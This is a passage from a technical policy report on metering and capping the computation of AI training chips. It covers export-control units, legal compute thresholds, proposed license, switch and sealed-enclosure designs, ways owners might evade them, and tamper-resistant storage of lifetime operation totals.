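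The executed multiply-accumulate seems to be the best unit for a cap on training, with operations in every format, including integer formats, counted equally. The meter should keep a separate tally for each format, so that an issuer could weight the formats differently later if 4-bit training turned out worse than it looks now. Clock cycles would make a good second meter because they are simple and set an upper bound. If a chipmaker could build only one meter and wanted it within a year, Petrie's choice of cycles would be reasonable, but regulators should then treat the cap as a limit on running time.

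### Export controls measure speed

US export controls have used several units for computing power over time. All of them rate how fast a machine can work, whereas a cap limits how much work it has done. But officials still had to decide how to treat numbers of different lengths, as anyone writing a cap must.

An early measure was the processing data rate, which a 1988 report from NIST, the US standards agency, describes as "essentially a bit processing rate". In the 1990s the US government used composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP multiplied each operation rate by 1/3 + (number of bits)/96. A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit one as 2/3 and a 16-bit one as 1/2, so shorter operations counted for more than their length alone would imply.

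By about 2000, critics regarded CTP as outdated. It measured newer processor designs poorly, and limits on single machines became less effective once buyers could link many weak computers into a strong one. A cap on single chips has the same weakness, because a training run can be split across many chips.

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. APP multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weights were meant to reflect the share of peak speed each kind of processor reached on real programs, so the unit includes an assumption about utilization.

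APP suits scientific computers, but it leaves out almost all the operations an AI accelerator does. A GB200 does 40 trillion FP64 operations per second, which comes to 36 WT if it counts as a vector processor. The October 2023 rules in the Federal Register (2023) set the APP limit for computers at 70 WT, so a single GB200 reaches about half the limit. The 10,000 trillion NVFP4 operations it can do per second don't count toward its APP. A chip that dropped native FP64 and emulated it with shorter numbers would have an APP of zero.

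The government kept APP and added a separate measure for AI chips. AMD (2026) still publishes APP values for its server processors. The new measure began as bit length times trillions of operations per second. In October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department replaced that with a more clearly defined quantity called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

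Here MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and the 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An H100 does about 495 trillion FP16 multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. In FP8 the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is about the same. Either way, it is more than three times the rule's main threshold of 4,800.

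A cap could borrow the formula's definitions. The bit length is the length of the longer input to the multiplication, so multiplying FP16 inputs and adding the product to an FP32 running sum counts as 16 bits. Integer and floating-point arithmetic count the same. For chips that can skip zeros, the rule uses the dense rate. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the rule uses the highest value, which matters for the GB300 and Rubin.

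Bit weighting makes more sense in export controls than in a cap on training. An exporter has to rate a chip before anyone knows which format the buyer will use, and TPP gives a figure that no choice of format can raise on a chip like the H100. A training cap applies while the chip is running, when a meter can detect which format each instruction uses. TPP is therefore a poor precedent for weighting a running total of operations, even though it is the best-defined unit in current law.

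TPP alone hasn't been enough for export controls either. According to Baker McKenzie, the 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which divides TPP by chip area, to stop buyers from evading the limit with more, smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant must report its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The 2026 rule uses versions of three of the candidates in the table, all expressed as rates.

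Rates are easier to check than totals. Under the 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP and bandwidth before each shipment, and can test a sample of the chips to do so. A laboratory can't test in advance how many operations a chip will perform over the next five years.

The government also adds up TPP. Exporters must state the total TPP of all the chips in a license application, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026. The January rule limits the total TPP of a given product exported to China and Macau to half the total shipped to US customers. These are caps on computing capacity. A thousand H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, could do up to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FP16 operations in a year, and as many again the next year. A lifetime cap would limit them to a fixed total of operations,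 however long the owner kept them.

### What AI laws count as an operation

AI laws use totals, but they define the unit much less carefully. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this excludes integer arithmetic, so training in INT8 would add nothing to the total. The definition could also inflate the total, because if storing each new running sum is an "assignment", a multiply-accumulate could count as three operations instead of two, raising every estimate by half.

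The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak rate and the average utilization. The other starts from the model's architecture, and for ordinary transformers it gives the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Both count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the extra operations from padding large matrices would fall well within that margin.

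California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", which avoids the EU's problem with INT8. An earlier US executive order, revoked in January 2025, used the same figure for its reporting requirement. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations", giving integer and floating-point operations as examples. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. None of these definitions gives a 4-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one, so they are closer to counting all multiply-accumulates equally than to TPP.

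A chip could count in most of these units by itself, and could include or exclude integer arithmetic as the law required. It could also keep a bit-weighted total modeled on TPP. The EU's term "assignment" would be harder to apply in a meter, but a regulator could settle that by publishing a rule for each type of instruction.

The chip cannot apply the thresholds, because they refer to the training of one model, whereas its counter covers everything that one chip does. California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so applying it requires knowing which earlier model a developer started from. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 applied to models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million, so a chip would also need data on what its owner pays for computing.

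## How would the proposed designs meter and stop a chip?

The most detailed published designs for metering and stopping a chip come from James Petrie, alone or with colleagues. One puts the meter and the switch in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Another places thousands of tiny switches among the chip's circuits, and a third uses a separate processor in a sealed case. All of them are meant to do more than cap arithmetic, such as disable stolen chips, so they don't always count what a training cap would need to have counted.

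### Licenses checked by firmware

Petrie kept his 2024 design simple so that a chipmaker could use a firmware update to add it to chips already in use. A license is a small file that lists the number of clock cycles it allows, the chip it is for, and a license number. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The firmware holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

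The chip then works through these steps:

1. At start-up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a license and checks it. The license must name this chip, carry a higher number than any license the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and have a valid signature.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new one and refuses to compute.
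4. If a license passes, the chip records its number, so that the same file won't work twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The chip runs normally while the allowance falls with each clock cycle. At zero, it halts and returns to step 2.

Suppose a chip has used license 41 and its owner loads licenses 42 and 43. If the chip uses 43 first, it will then reject 42, because it accepts only licenses numbered higher than any it has already used. The rule is crude, but the chip has to store only one number instead of a list of every license it has accepted.

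Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts an H100 about six days. A cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 290,000 licenses a year, and its operator would want to load several in advance so that the chips wouldn't have to wait for new ones. Petrie expects software to automate most of this. He proposes that the regulator approve the licenses and the chipmaker's existing servers distribute them. He doesn't want chipmakers to decide who gets a license, because refusing a customer would hurt their business.

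The chip in this design tracks only its remaining allowance, not its lifetime total. It loses that record when the power goes off unless it has secure, rewritable memory. The issuer's records are the closest thing to a lifetime total. If an issuer has granted a chip 50 licenses of 10¹⁵ cycles each, the chip can have run for at most 5 × 10¹⁶ cycles, provided nobody has cheated.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the H100 already checks its firmware and rejects older versions, which are two of the features the design needs. It is less clear how much spare secure memory the H100 has for recording used licenses. For chips without enough, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts, which the regulator signs and returns. An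 old reply wouldn't match a new request, so the chip wouldn't need to keep a record of used licenses.

### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), is based on that exchange of a random request for a signed reply. The firmware version has one meter and one halt mechanism, so anyone who defeats either can use the chip indefinitely. Petrie's design divides the job among thousands of "security blocks". Each block controls a small circuit the chip needs to work properly, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right depending on its address.

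Every block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the license issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a hardwired public key and, if the license is genuine, adds the permitted amount to its allowance. Each operation of the guarded circuit reduces the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block turns the circuit off.

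This is a dead man's switch, since the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location.

The circuit that checks signatures in each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block tight, because protection against physical attacks takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. Petrie's figures support this, since they leave only about 4,000 transistors for everything except the signature check. But blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5% of the H100's transistors, so space probably isn't the main obstacle. Fitting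 thousands of blocks into a fast chip without slowing it down may be harder.

A block counts only the operations it gates, which is a bigger limitation for a compute cap. A block on an adder counts that adder's additions, and a block on a data switch counts packets. The design doesn't combine these counts into a total for the chip's arithmetic. How a block's count relates to that total would also depend on how much of a program's work passes through the block's circuit, which could change with the number format or the shape of the matrices.

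The busiest block would in effect set the limit. If every block receives an allowance of 10¹² and a program uses one circuit twice as often as the average one, that circuit turns off while the average block still has half its allowance left. To cap arithmetic accurately, a designer would have to place some blocks in the tensor cores, where each count corresponds to a known number of multiply-accumulates. Petrie suggests that future blocks could sign a record of the computations they have gated, so that an inspector could work out a total.

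Renewing so many allowances would also require many signatures. Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 per second. He also estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which might worry data centers that keep their networks isolated. But at 16 bytes per number, 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. That is still a small file, but because its contents look random, a data center would find it hard to confirm that the file contained nothing else.

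### A separate processor in a sealed case

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on a sealed enclosure called a flexHEG for their tamper-resistant cap. Inside it, a supervising processor stores the rule and can stop the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this a "guarantee processor" and describes it as a general-purpose processor, ideally with an open-source design. Outsiders could inspect the small processor's design without seeing the accelerator's trade secrets.

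Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favor a design in which all data and instructions reach the accelerator through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can monitor this flow and, if it also handles enforcement, cut it off. Without incoming data or instructions, the accelerator soon has nothing to process, so the chip needs no internal switch.

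The interlock still needs a meter. Petrie and Aarne give a worked example of operation counting, but they assume the interlock can already keep an up-to-date count for its own accelerator. They suggest it could read the chip's performance counters, scan the programs the chip runs or estimate the count from power use. The performance counters would give the best figures, but the guarantee processor would then have to rely on the accelerator to report them correctly.

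Scanning programs requires less trust. In one scheme, the developer declares each operation, including matrix sizes, and the guarantee processor adds up the counts. It checks a declaration by recomputing a random part of the result. When two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices are multiplied, recomputing 1,000 of the 16.8 million entries takes about 8.2 million operations, or 0.006% of the operations in the full multiplication.

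This check catches a developer who declares work that the chip didn't do. Undeclared work is a bigger problem for a cap. The interlock helps there because every incoming instruction passes through it. A count based on declared sizes would also leave out padding.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 kernels (small programs) a second, which looks far too low. An H100 takes 139 microseconds to do a 4,096-wide FP16 matrix multiplication at peak speed, so even at 25% utilization it would do about 1,800 of them a second. The guarantee processor would have to keep up with that rate. For a simple total, at least, it could add each kernel's count to the sum and discard the kernel's description.

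The best place for the interlock is also uncertain. An H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes per second with its memory, 900 billion with nearby chips over fast links and 128 billion over its connection to the wider network. An interlock close to the memory would intercept nearly all of this traffic but would have to be extremely fast. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the H100's, compared with 3% for the fast links and 0.5% for the wider network connection. Ansari considers the total overhead of passing all traffic through another processor an open question.

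The enclosure has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat while preventing physical access to the chip. It can be tamper-evident, showing inspectors whether someone has opened it, or tamper-responsive, permanently disabling the accelerator when someone tries to open it. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for a treaty with regular inspections. A lifetime cap needs a tamper-responsive one, because an owner who didn't mind being caught could otherwise open the enclosure and keep using the chip.

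Similar enclosures exist for the small processors that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They think a determined government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Technicians also can't open a sealed case to replace a broken part. A case around a whole rack could include spare accelerators, but one successful break-in would expose all the chips inside.

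### Checking one meter against another

An owner who can make one meter read low might not be able to alter a second one to match. Petrie's 2024 paper recommends several readings and consistency checks, and says that a failed check must carry a penalty, such as loss of the rest of the current license. Otherwise the owner could keep trying until the readings happened to agree.

Tensor-active cycles would provide the most precise check on operation counts. An H100 needs about 1.85 × 10¹⁴ fully busy cycles for 10²⁰ FP16 operations and half as many for 10²⁰ FP8 operations. If the chip has tallied both amounts, its cycle counter should have risen by about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. NVIDIA's engineers found a close match on the H100 in these formats, but the check would need a wider tolerance for 4-bit work on newer chips.

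A single fault or attack could affect both meters in this check because they sit on the same chip, perhaps on neighboring wires. An energy meter can instead sit off the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes, and they mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution.

Energy gives a much rougher check than active cycles. An H100 that draws 700 watts for a week could do 1.2 × 10²¹ FP8 operations at peak speed, but only 1.5 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations at 25% utilization, assuming about the same power draw. An energy reading would therefore not reveal that an operation counter read 20% low. A sensible design would use active cycles to find small errors and energy to catch an attack on the whole chip.

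False alarms limit how strict the checks can be. If a check wrongly failed on one chip in a thousand each month, a cluster of 5,000 chips would have about five false alarms a month, and an honest owner would lose a license each time. A designer could require several failures in a row before the penalty applied, but this would also give cheaters more time before they were penalized.

### Halt, or slow to 1%?

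Petrie's firmware halts the chip when the allowance runs out. RAND's version of the license, as Ansari describes it, reduces the chip to 1% of its computing performance. At that speed an H100 could do at most about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FP16 operations a year, so a chip that had used up a lifetime cap of 10²² operations would need 32 years to do another 10²².

Slowing a chip that has used up its allowance is less strict than stopping it. A group of 32,000 or more such H100s, each running at 1% of peak speed, could do 10²⁵ operations in a year. Slowing chips to 1% is still much stricter than turning off only their tensor cores, which would leave each with about 7% of its peak speed.

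A chip that is slowed instead of halted can still save its work, run diagnostics and accept a new license. If the issuer makes a mistake, work is delayed but does not stop completely. A halting design can keep some of these benefits if it stops only the arithmetic and leaves the firmware running.

When a security block turns off its circuit, the rest of the chip may keep running and produce wrong answers, which is worse for the user than a clean stop. Petrie relies on this effect to make a chip with missing permissions useless. To protect honest owners from this, a controller could monitor the allowances and pause the chip shortly before any of them reaches zero.

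A full halt is also the more controversial choice. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure, and it rejects comparisons with remote wipe on smartphones because the user controls that feature. U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the draft left throttling to a later feasibility study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. A license that expires automatically might conflict with that condition unless owners could appeal first.

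### One exhausted chip among thousands

Petrie's two papers deal with chips one at a time, but large training runs use thousands of them together. In each training step, every chip does its share of the arithmetic, exchanges results with the others and waits until all have finished, so one chip without an allowance can hold up the entire job.

Suppose a step on 5,000 chips takes 10 seconds, with 8 for arithmetic and 2 for communication. If one chip falls to 1% of its speed, its arithmetic takes 800 seconds and the whole step takes 802. The job then runs about 80 times slower, although the other 4,999 chips are still allowed to run at full speed. If the chip halts instead, the others wait until the software detects the halt, and the operator restarts the job from its last saved state with a spare chip. For a large job, a halt may be less disruptive than a slowdown because the software detects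 it sooner.

Chips in the same job do similar amounts of work, so they would run out at about the same time if they started with equal allowances. But if 4,999 chips each have 10²¹ operations left and a replacement has only half as many, the job stops when the replacement runs out, leaving about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations unused on the other chips. If the cap is refillable, the issuer can solve this by granting the replacement another license. Under a lifetime cap, operators would have to group chips by how many operations they had left, or keep spares with large remaining allowances.

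An allowance counted in clock cycles keeps falling while 4,999 chips wait for one, but an allowance counted in operations doesn't. A ten-minute wait uses only about 0.1% of Petrie's sample license. A power failure would waste far more under the basic firmware design, because every chip would lose the rest of its current license, about three days of running time on average.

Each security block adds a possible point of failure. A job on 5,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each depends on 50 million separate allowances. If one license in a billion failed to arrive correctly, a job that renewed its licenses twice a day would have a failure about every ten days. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore contact with the issuer. This would also allow time to replace a faulty license.

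### Does one flaw unlock every chip?

The designs have different weak points, and the papers propose a countermeasure for each.

| Design | Weakness | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The owner installs firmware without the limit | The chip accepts only signed firmware and refuses older versions |
| Firmware | The owner uses a license twice or on several chips | License numbers must rise, and each chip has a permanent identity |
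| Firmware | The meter reads too low | A second meter checks it, with a penalty for disagreement |
| Security blocks | A program avoids the guarded circuits | Auditors confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks |
| Security blocks | Someone disturbs or alters the circuits | Thousands of blocks sit right beside the circuits they guard, some with fault detectors |
| Guarantee processor | Someone opens the enclosure | Sensors disable the chip, or seals reveal the damage |
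| Guarantee processor | The manufacturer hides a back door | Inspectors compare sample chips with a public design |
| All | A thief steals the key that signs licenses | Several independent parties must sign each license |

Rohlf (2024), in an essay skeptical of such mechanisms, argues that the cost of defeating them must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. An attacker who finds a software flaw shared by every device can unlock all of them cheaply, but unlocking 10,000 chips may cost more than it is worth if each one has to be taken apart. The firmware design is the weakest by this standard because every chip of a given model runs the same code.

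Petrie argues that security blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat every block on a chip without damaging the chip. This is convincing for physical attacks but less so for design flaws, because 10,000 copies of a faulty circuit all have the same fault. To address this, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different cryptography, including methods that should withstand quantum computers. Others would use no cryptography and instead hold 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows. Each license would have to include the 50 bits that the block requests, and after five years of roughly monthly licenses, about half of the secret would remain unused. The variety should help, but each additional kind of block is another circuit to design and test.

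Ansari thinks the goal should be to make evading the cap cost companies and well-funded private groups more than complying with it, rather than to achieve absolute security. Governments could probably defeat the cap on individual chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, and inspectors might find the evidence. Ansari worries more about a government tampering with the design or manufacture of chips, since that could affect an entire production run.

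### How close are these designs to working?

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", which corresponds to the second or third of nine levels on the usual scale of technological readiness. Ansari based this rating on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. One of those sources puts on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no functional prototypes exist. Ansari gives hardware off-switches the same rating.

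The review also compares ways to build a meter. Security blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no common barrier around them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure. Adapting the existing performance counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a hostile owner because firmware can access the counters. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies generally cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements. The accuracy tests that NVIDIA's engineers published a month later strengthen the case for adapted counters where owners cooperate.

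Prototypes cover only parts of metering and stopping a chip. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) implemented a hardware switch that can disable or slow computing on two GPU designs, but an outside monitor, rather than an operation count, triggers it. The flexHEG prototype that measures power covers part of the metering.

Even a finished design would need years to have much effect. CSIS says that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years from concept to validation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between 2030 and 2034. Firmware updates or add-on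 processors could be quicker but somewhat less secure.

### Two commercial precedents

Intel On Demand was a product that combined several parts of a compute cap. Intel offered it on two generations of Xeon server processors, either as a one-time license that activates a feature or as a pay-per-use service. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software writes the license into permanent memory on the processor, hardware checks it against a certificate installed earlier, and the feature becomes fully active after a restart. The processor can also produce a "meter certificate", which, according to a Linux kernel update, gives access to usage figures for the pay-per-use service. The meter was for billing, though, and Intel's customers had much less to gain from a false reading than a developer under a training cap would.

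Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is ending the program and that its public code repository closed to changes in November 2025. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* attributes the program's failure to customers refusing to pay extra for features already built into processors they had bought. A legal requirement could overcome that resistance, but a chipmaker that added a cap voluntarily might lose sales to one that didn't.

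NVIDIA's mining limiter is a closer precedent for slowing a chip. In 2021 the company began selling gaming GPUs that detected the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and roughly halved its speed. But within weeks NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit from one of these GPUs, and by 2022 mining programs had recovered nearly all of the lost speed. Petrie thinks his firmware design would probably be simpler to build than the limiter, because it doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another.

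Petrie anticipates that kind of mistake. A chip can block older firmware only after a corrected version is installed, so a faulty release could stay in use indefinitely on chips whose owners never update. An issuer could require proof of the update before granting more licenses, but a chip whose firmware no longer enforces the limit can keep running without them.

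## Can a chip remember its total and know when a month has passed?

In Petrie's designs, the license issuer keeps the long-term record, and a chip usually loses its unused allowance when the power goes off. With a lifetime cap, no issuer keeps that record, so the chip has to recover the total work it has done since it left the factory every time it starts. A per-period cap needs a similar memory, because otherwise the owner could restart the chip to get a fresh quota. It also needs a source of time that the owner can't manipulate.

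### A small number that is hard to save

At its FP16 peak, an H100 would do about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in five years. A 78-bit counter can hold that number, since 2⁷⁸ is about 3 × 10²³. A GB200 that did nothing but NVFP4 arithmetic for five years would need 81 bits. The chip can keep the running count in ordinary registers, but these lose their contents when the power goes off, so it has to copy the total regularly to non-volatile memory.

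The obvious place to store the total is flash, the rewritable memory in solid-state drives. Flash cells typically wear out after between a few thousand and 100,000 rewrites. If the cells lasted 100,000 rewrites, a chip that always wrote to the same ones could save its total every 26 minutes for five years. If it rotated the writes among 1,000 locations, it could save the total every second or two over the same period.

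Wear is a bigger constraint in the small protected memories inside processors. Under Intel On Demand, a licensing scheme for server processors that Intel is ending, the processor sets warning flags when its permanent memory reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates it allows (Intel, 2022). The same documentation describes a master counter that only goes up. It counts the time the processor has been powered on, in seconds by default, and its 32 bits are enough for 136 years. A 32-bit counter of single operations would overflow on an H100 in about four microseconds.

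Intel's meter also shows how long a real product can go between saves. The meter reading that outsiders can verify changes only every eight hours, according to *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* (Box, 2024), an Intel engineer's update to Linux. Software can read a live value in between, but without the same guarantee. Saving every eight hours takes about 5,500 writes in five years, which causes little wear on the memory. An H100 at its FP16 peak would do 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations between saves, or 0.3% of a lifetime cap of 10²².

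### How an owner could bring back an old total

Suppose a flash chip beside the accelerator holds a total of 2 × 10²¹ operations in March. The owner copies its contents and runs the accelerator until June, when the total has reached 5 × 10²¹. The owner then switches off the power and writes the March copy back, which gives the accelerator another 3 × 10²¹ operations. A cryptographic signature on the total doesn't prevent this, because the accelerator signed the March version and that signature is still valid. Petrie makes the same point about records of used licenses.

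A protected monotonic counter is harder to lower because it keeps the total in rewritable memory behind a circuit that accepts only increases. It is secure only if nobody can bypass that circuit.

One-way memory doesn't need such a circuit because nothing can clear its bits. It consists of fuses, which are connections that the chip can burn through once, or antifuses, which are gaps that a high voltage turns into permanent connections. Kim, Tan and colleagues (2019) write in *Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* that programming an antifuse changes so little of the chip, usually within tens of nanometers, that reading its contents by reverse engineering is almost impossible. A cap has little need for that secrecy because a total of operations isn't very sensitive, but it does need bits that the owner can't unset.

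| Memory | Saves in five years | Can the owner restore an old total? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritable flash | Millions, with rotation | Yes, by copying old contents back |
| Protected monotonic counter | Thousands or more, depending on wear | Only by getting past the protection |
| One-way memory | One for each bit | No, but the owner might block new writes |

### Two thousand bits that the chip can set only once

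One-way memory can't store a running total as an ordinary binary number, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100), for example, means clearing two bits. The chip could write each new total in unused space, but 2,000 bits would hold only 25 totals of 78 bits each. A tally works better, with the chip setting one more bit each time it completes a fixed amount of work.

The figure of 2,000 comes from Petrie, who describes a security block that sets one antifuse bit for each daily license and so needs about 2,000 bits for five years. Ten thousand such blocks would need 20 million bits, but a single total for the whole chip needs only one set of 2,000. If 2,000 bits cover five years of work at an H100's peak FP16 rate, each bit stands for about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 22 hours. A lower lifetime cap of 10²² operations allows finer steps of 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 84 minutes at peak.

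Chips already in use have less room to store a total. Petrie guesses that they may have tens or hundreds of unused bits in their eFuses, the electrically programmable fuses that also record the oldest firmware version a chip will accept. If 100 bits had to last five years, each would stand for about 18 days of computing at the chip's peak rate.

With steps this large, it matters a lot whether the chip sets the bit before or after doing the work. If it sets the bit afterward, an owner could let the chip run for 21 hours, save the model being trained, cut the power and start again. The chip would never finish a step, so its tally would never rise, and the owner would lose only the few minutes it takes to restart.

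The chip can prevent this by charging for each step in advance:

1. The chip has set 400 of its 2,000 bits. It sets bit 401 and reads it back to check that the write worked.
2. It adds 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to an allowance in its ordinary registers.
3. It works until that allowance runs out, then sets bit 402 and continues.
4. If the power fails five hours into a step, the registers lose the other 17 hours' worth. When the chip restarts, it sets the next bit before doing any more work.

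The tally can now be higher than the work the chip has done, but never lower. If the power is cut, the owner loses part of a step and regains none of the operations already counted.

Setting each bit before granting the allowance it records also protects against another attack. Writing to antifuses takes a high voltage, and Petrie warns that an owner might be able to disable its source. Embedded antifuse memories often generate the voltage with charge pumps on the chip itself, as Kim and colleagues describe, which are harder to reach. An owner who disabled them anyway would get no more allowance, because the chip couldn't set its next bit. If the chip set the bit only after the work was done, the owner could block the write and keep using the chip.

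Honest owners lose a little of their chips' totals this way. An unplanned power cut wastes half a step on average. A chip that restarts once a month for five years would lose 60 half-steps, or 30 of its 2,000 bits, 1.5% of its total. With only 100 bits, the same restarts would waste 30%. If one power failure makes 5,000 chips in a cluster each lose half of a 22-hour step, together they lose about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

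Saving the unused part of a step in flash before a planned shutdown would avoid most of this waste. But an owner could then restore the same flash contents after every restart and reuse the same 17 hours forever, even though nobody can clear the one-way bits.

To prevent this, the chip could keep a second tally, which counts restarts, and save its value with the remainder. When the chip started up, it would accept the remainder only if the saved value matched the tally. It would then advance the tally by setting another bit, so that no saved remainder worked twice. Five hundred extra bits would allow a restart every three and a half days for five years. After a sudden power cut, the chip would still lose the rest of its step, because it would have had no chance to save a valid remainder.

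### Can physical wear record a chip's use?

Engineers have also designed small sensors that show how long a chip has run. These help detect counterfeits, since dishonest sellers remove used chips from old equipment and sell them as new. Some sensors count clock cycles and store the result in antifuses, much like the tally above. Others measure wear in the chip's transistors or wires.

The antifuse sensors have the same trade-off between accuracy and space. *Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor and Robust and High-Quality PUFs for Counterfeit IC Detection* (2015) proposes a wear sensor meant to detect minutes or even seconds of use. The paper notes that an antifuse sensor can also detect short use, but that its memory size limits its accuracy. With 2,000 bits, one step is 0.05% of the full range, which is more than accurate enough for a cap.

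Wear sensors often use a ring oscillator, a loop of simple circuits whose output switches back and forth continuously. The loop slows down as its transistors age. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that such sensors can tell used chips from new ones with over 99% accuracy within a month of moderate use. Measuring how much a chip has been used is much harder. The paper adds that its authors knew of no systems that included aging-detection hardware.

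A ring oscillator slows quickly at first and then levels off, so it measures long use poorly. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a 1% difference in frequency late in a chip's life could correspond to about 30 months of use. A ring oscillator would therefore be least accurate near the limit of a lifetime cap, where accuracy matters most.

One proposal for timing longer periods uses thin wires that wear out on schedule. A steady current gradually moves the metal atoms in a wire, and the sensor treats the wire as failed once its resistance has risen by 10%. In 1,000 simulations of wires designed to last about a year, a single wire failed within 5% of the intended time in 88.64% of runs, and a group of six did so in 98.66%. Five sensors with ten wires each would cover about 0.01% of a chip 5 mm square.

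The signal from a failed wire could also lock the chip, making the wire a crude lifetime cap with no counter to reset. An error of 5% would be tolerable for a cap, but that figure depends heavily on an assumption that the lifetimes of individual wires vary by only about 3%. The wire also measures how long current has flowed, not how much arithmetic the chip has done, so a designer would have to send current through it only while the tensor cores were busy. Even then, the measurement wouldn't distinguish FP16 from FP8 operations.

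Heat is also a problem because a hot chip ages faster. *Differential Aging Sensor to Detect Recycled ICs using Sub-threshold Leakage Current*, by Alnuayri, Khursheed and colleagues, describes a simulated sensor that measures how long a ring oscillator takes to lose its charge after it switches off. Worn transistors leak less current, so the charge takes longer to drain. The table shows how much longer it took than on a new chip.

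| Time in use | At 25°C | At 50°C | At 75°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 months | 26% | 40% | 59% |
| 1 year | 45% | 68% | 104% |
| 3 years | 60% | 91% | 143% |

A reading of about 60% could therefore mean three years at 25°C or three months at 75°C. Unless the chip also kept a trustworthy record of its temperature, a cap that relied on this sensor would be much looser for owners with better cooling.

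Wear sensors seem too inaccurate to enforce a cap, but they could help inspectors check compliance, because resetting a chip's digital total doesn't undo the wear on its transistors. Inspectors also wouldn't have to test every chip. *Detection of fraudulently recycled integrated circuits*, which proposes another wear sensor, finds that a random sample of 130 chips is enough to identify a recycled batch. A similar sample from a cluster of 5,000 chips might reveal that some with totals near zero had been running for years.

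### What happened to used Seagate drives

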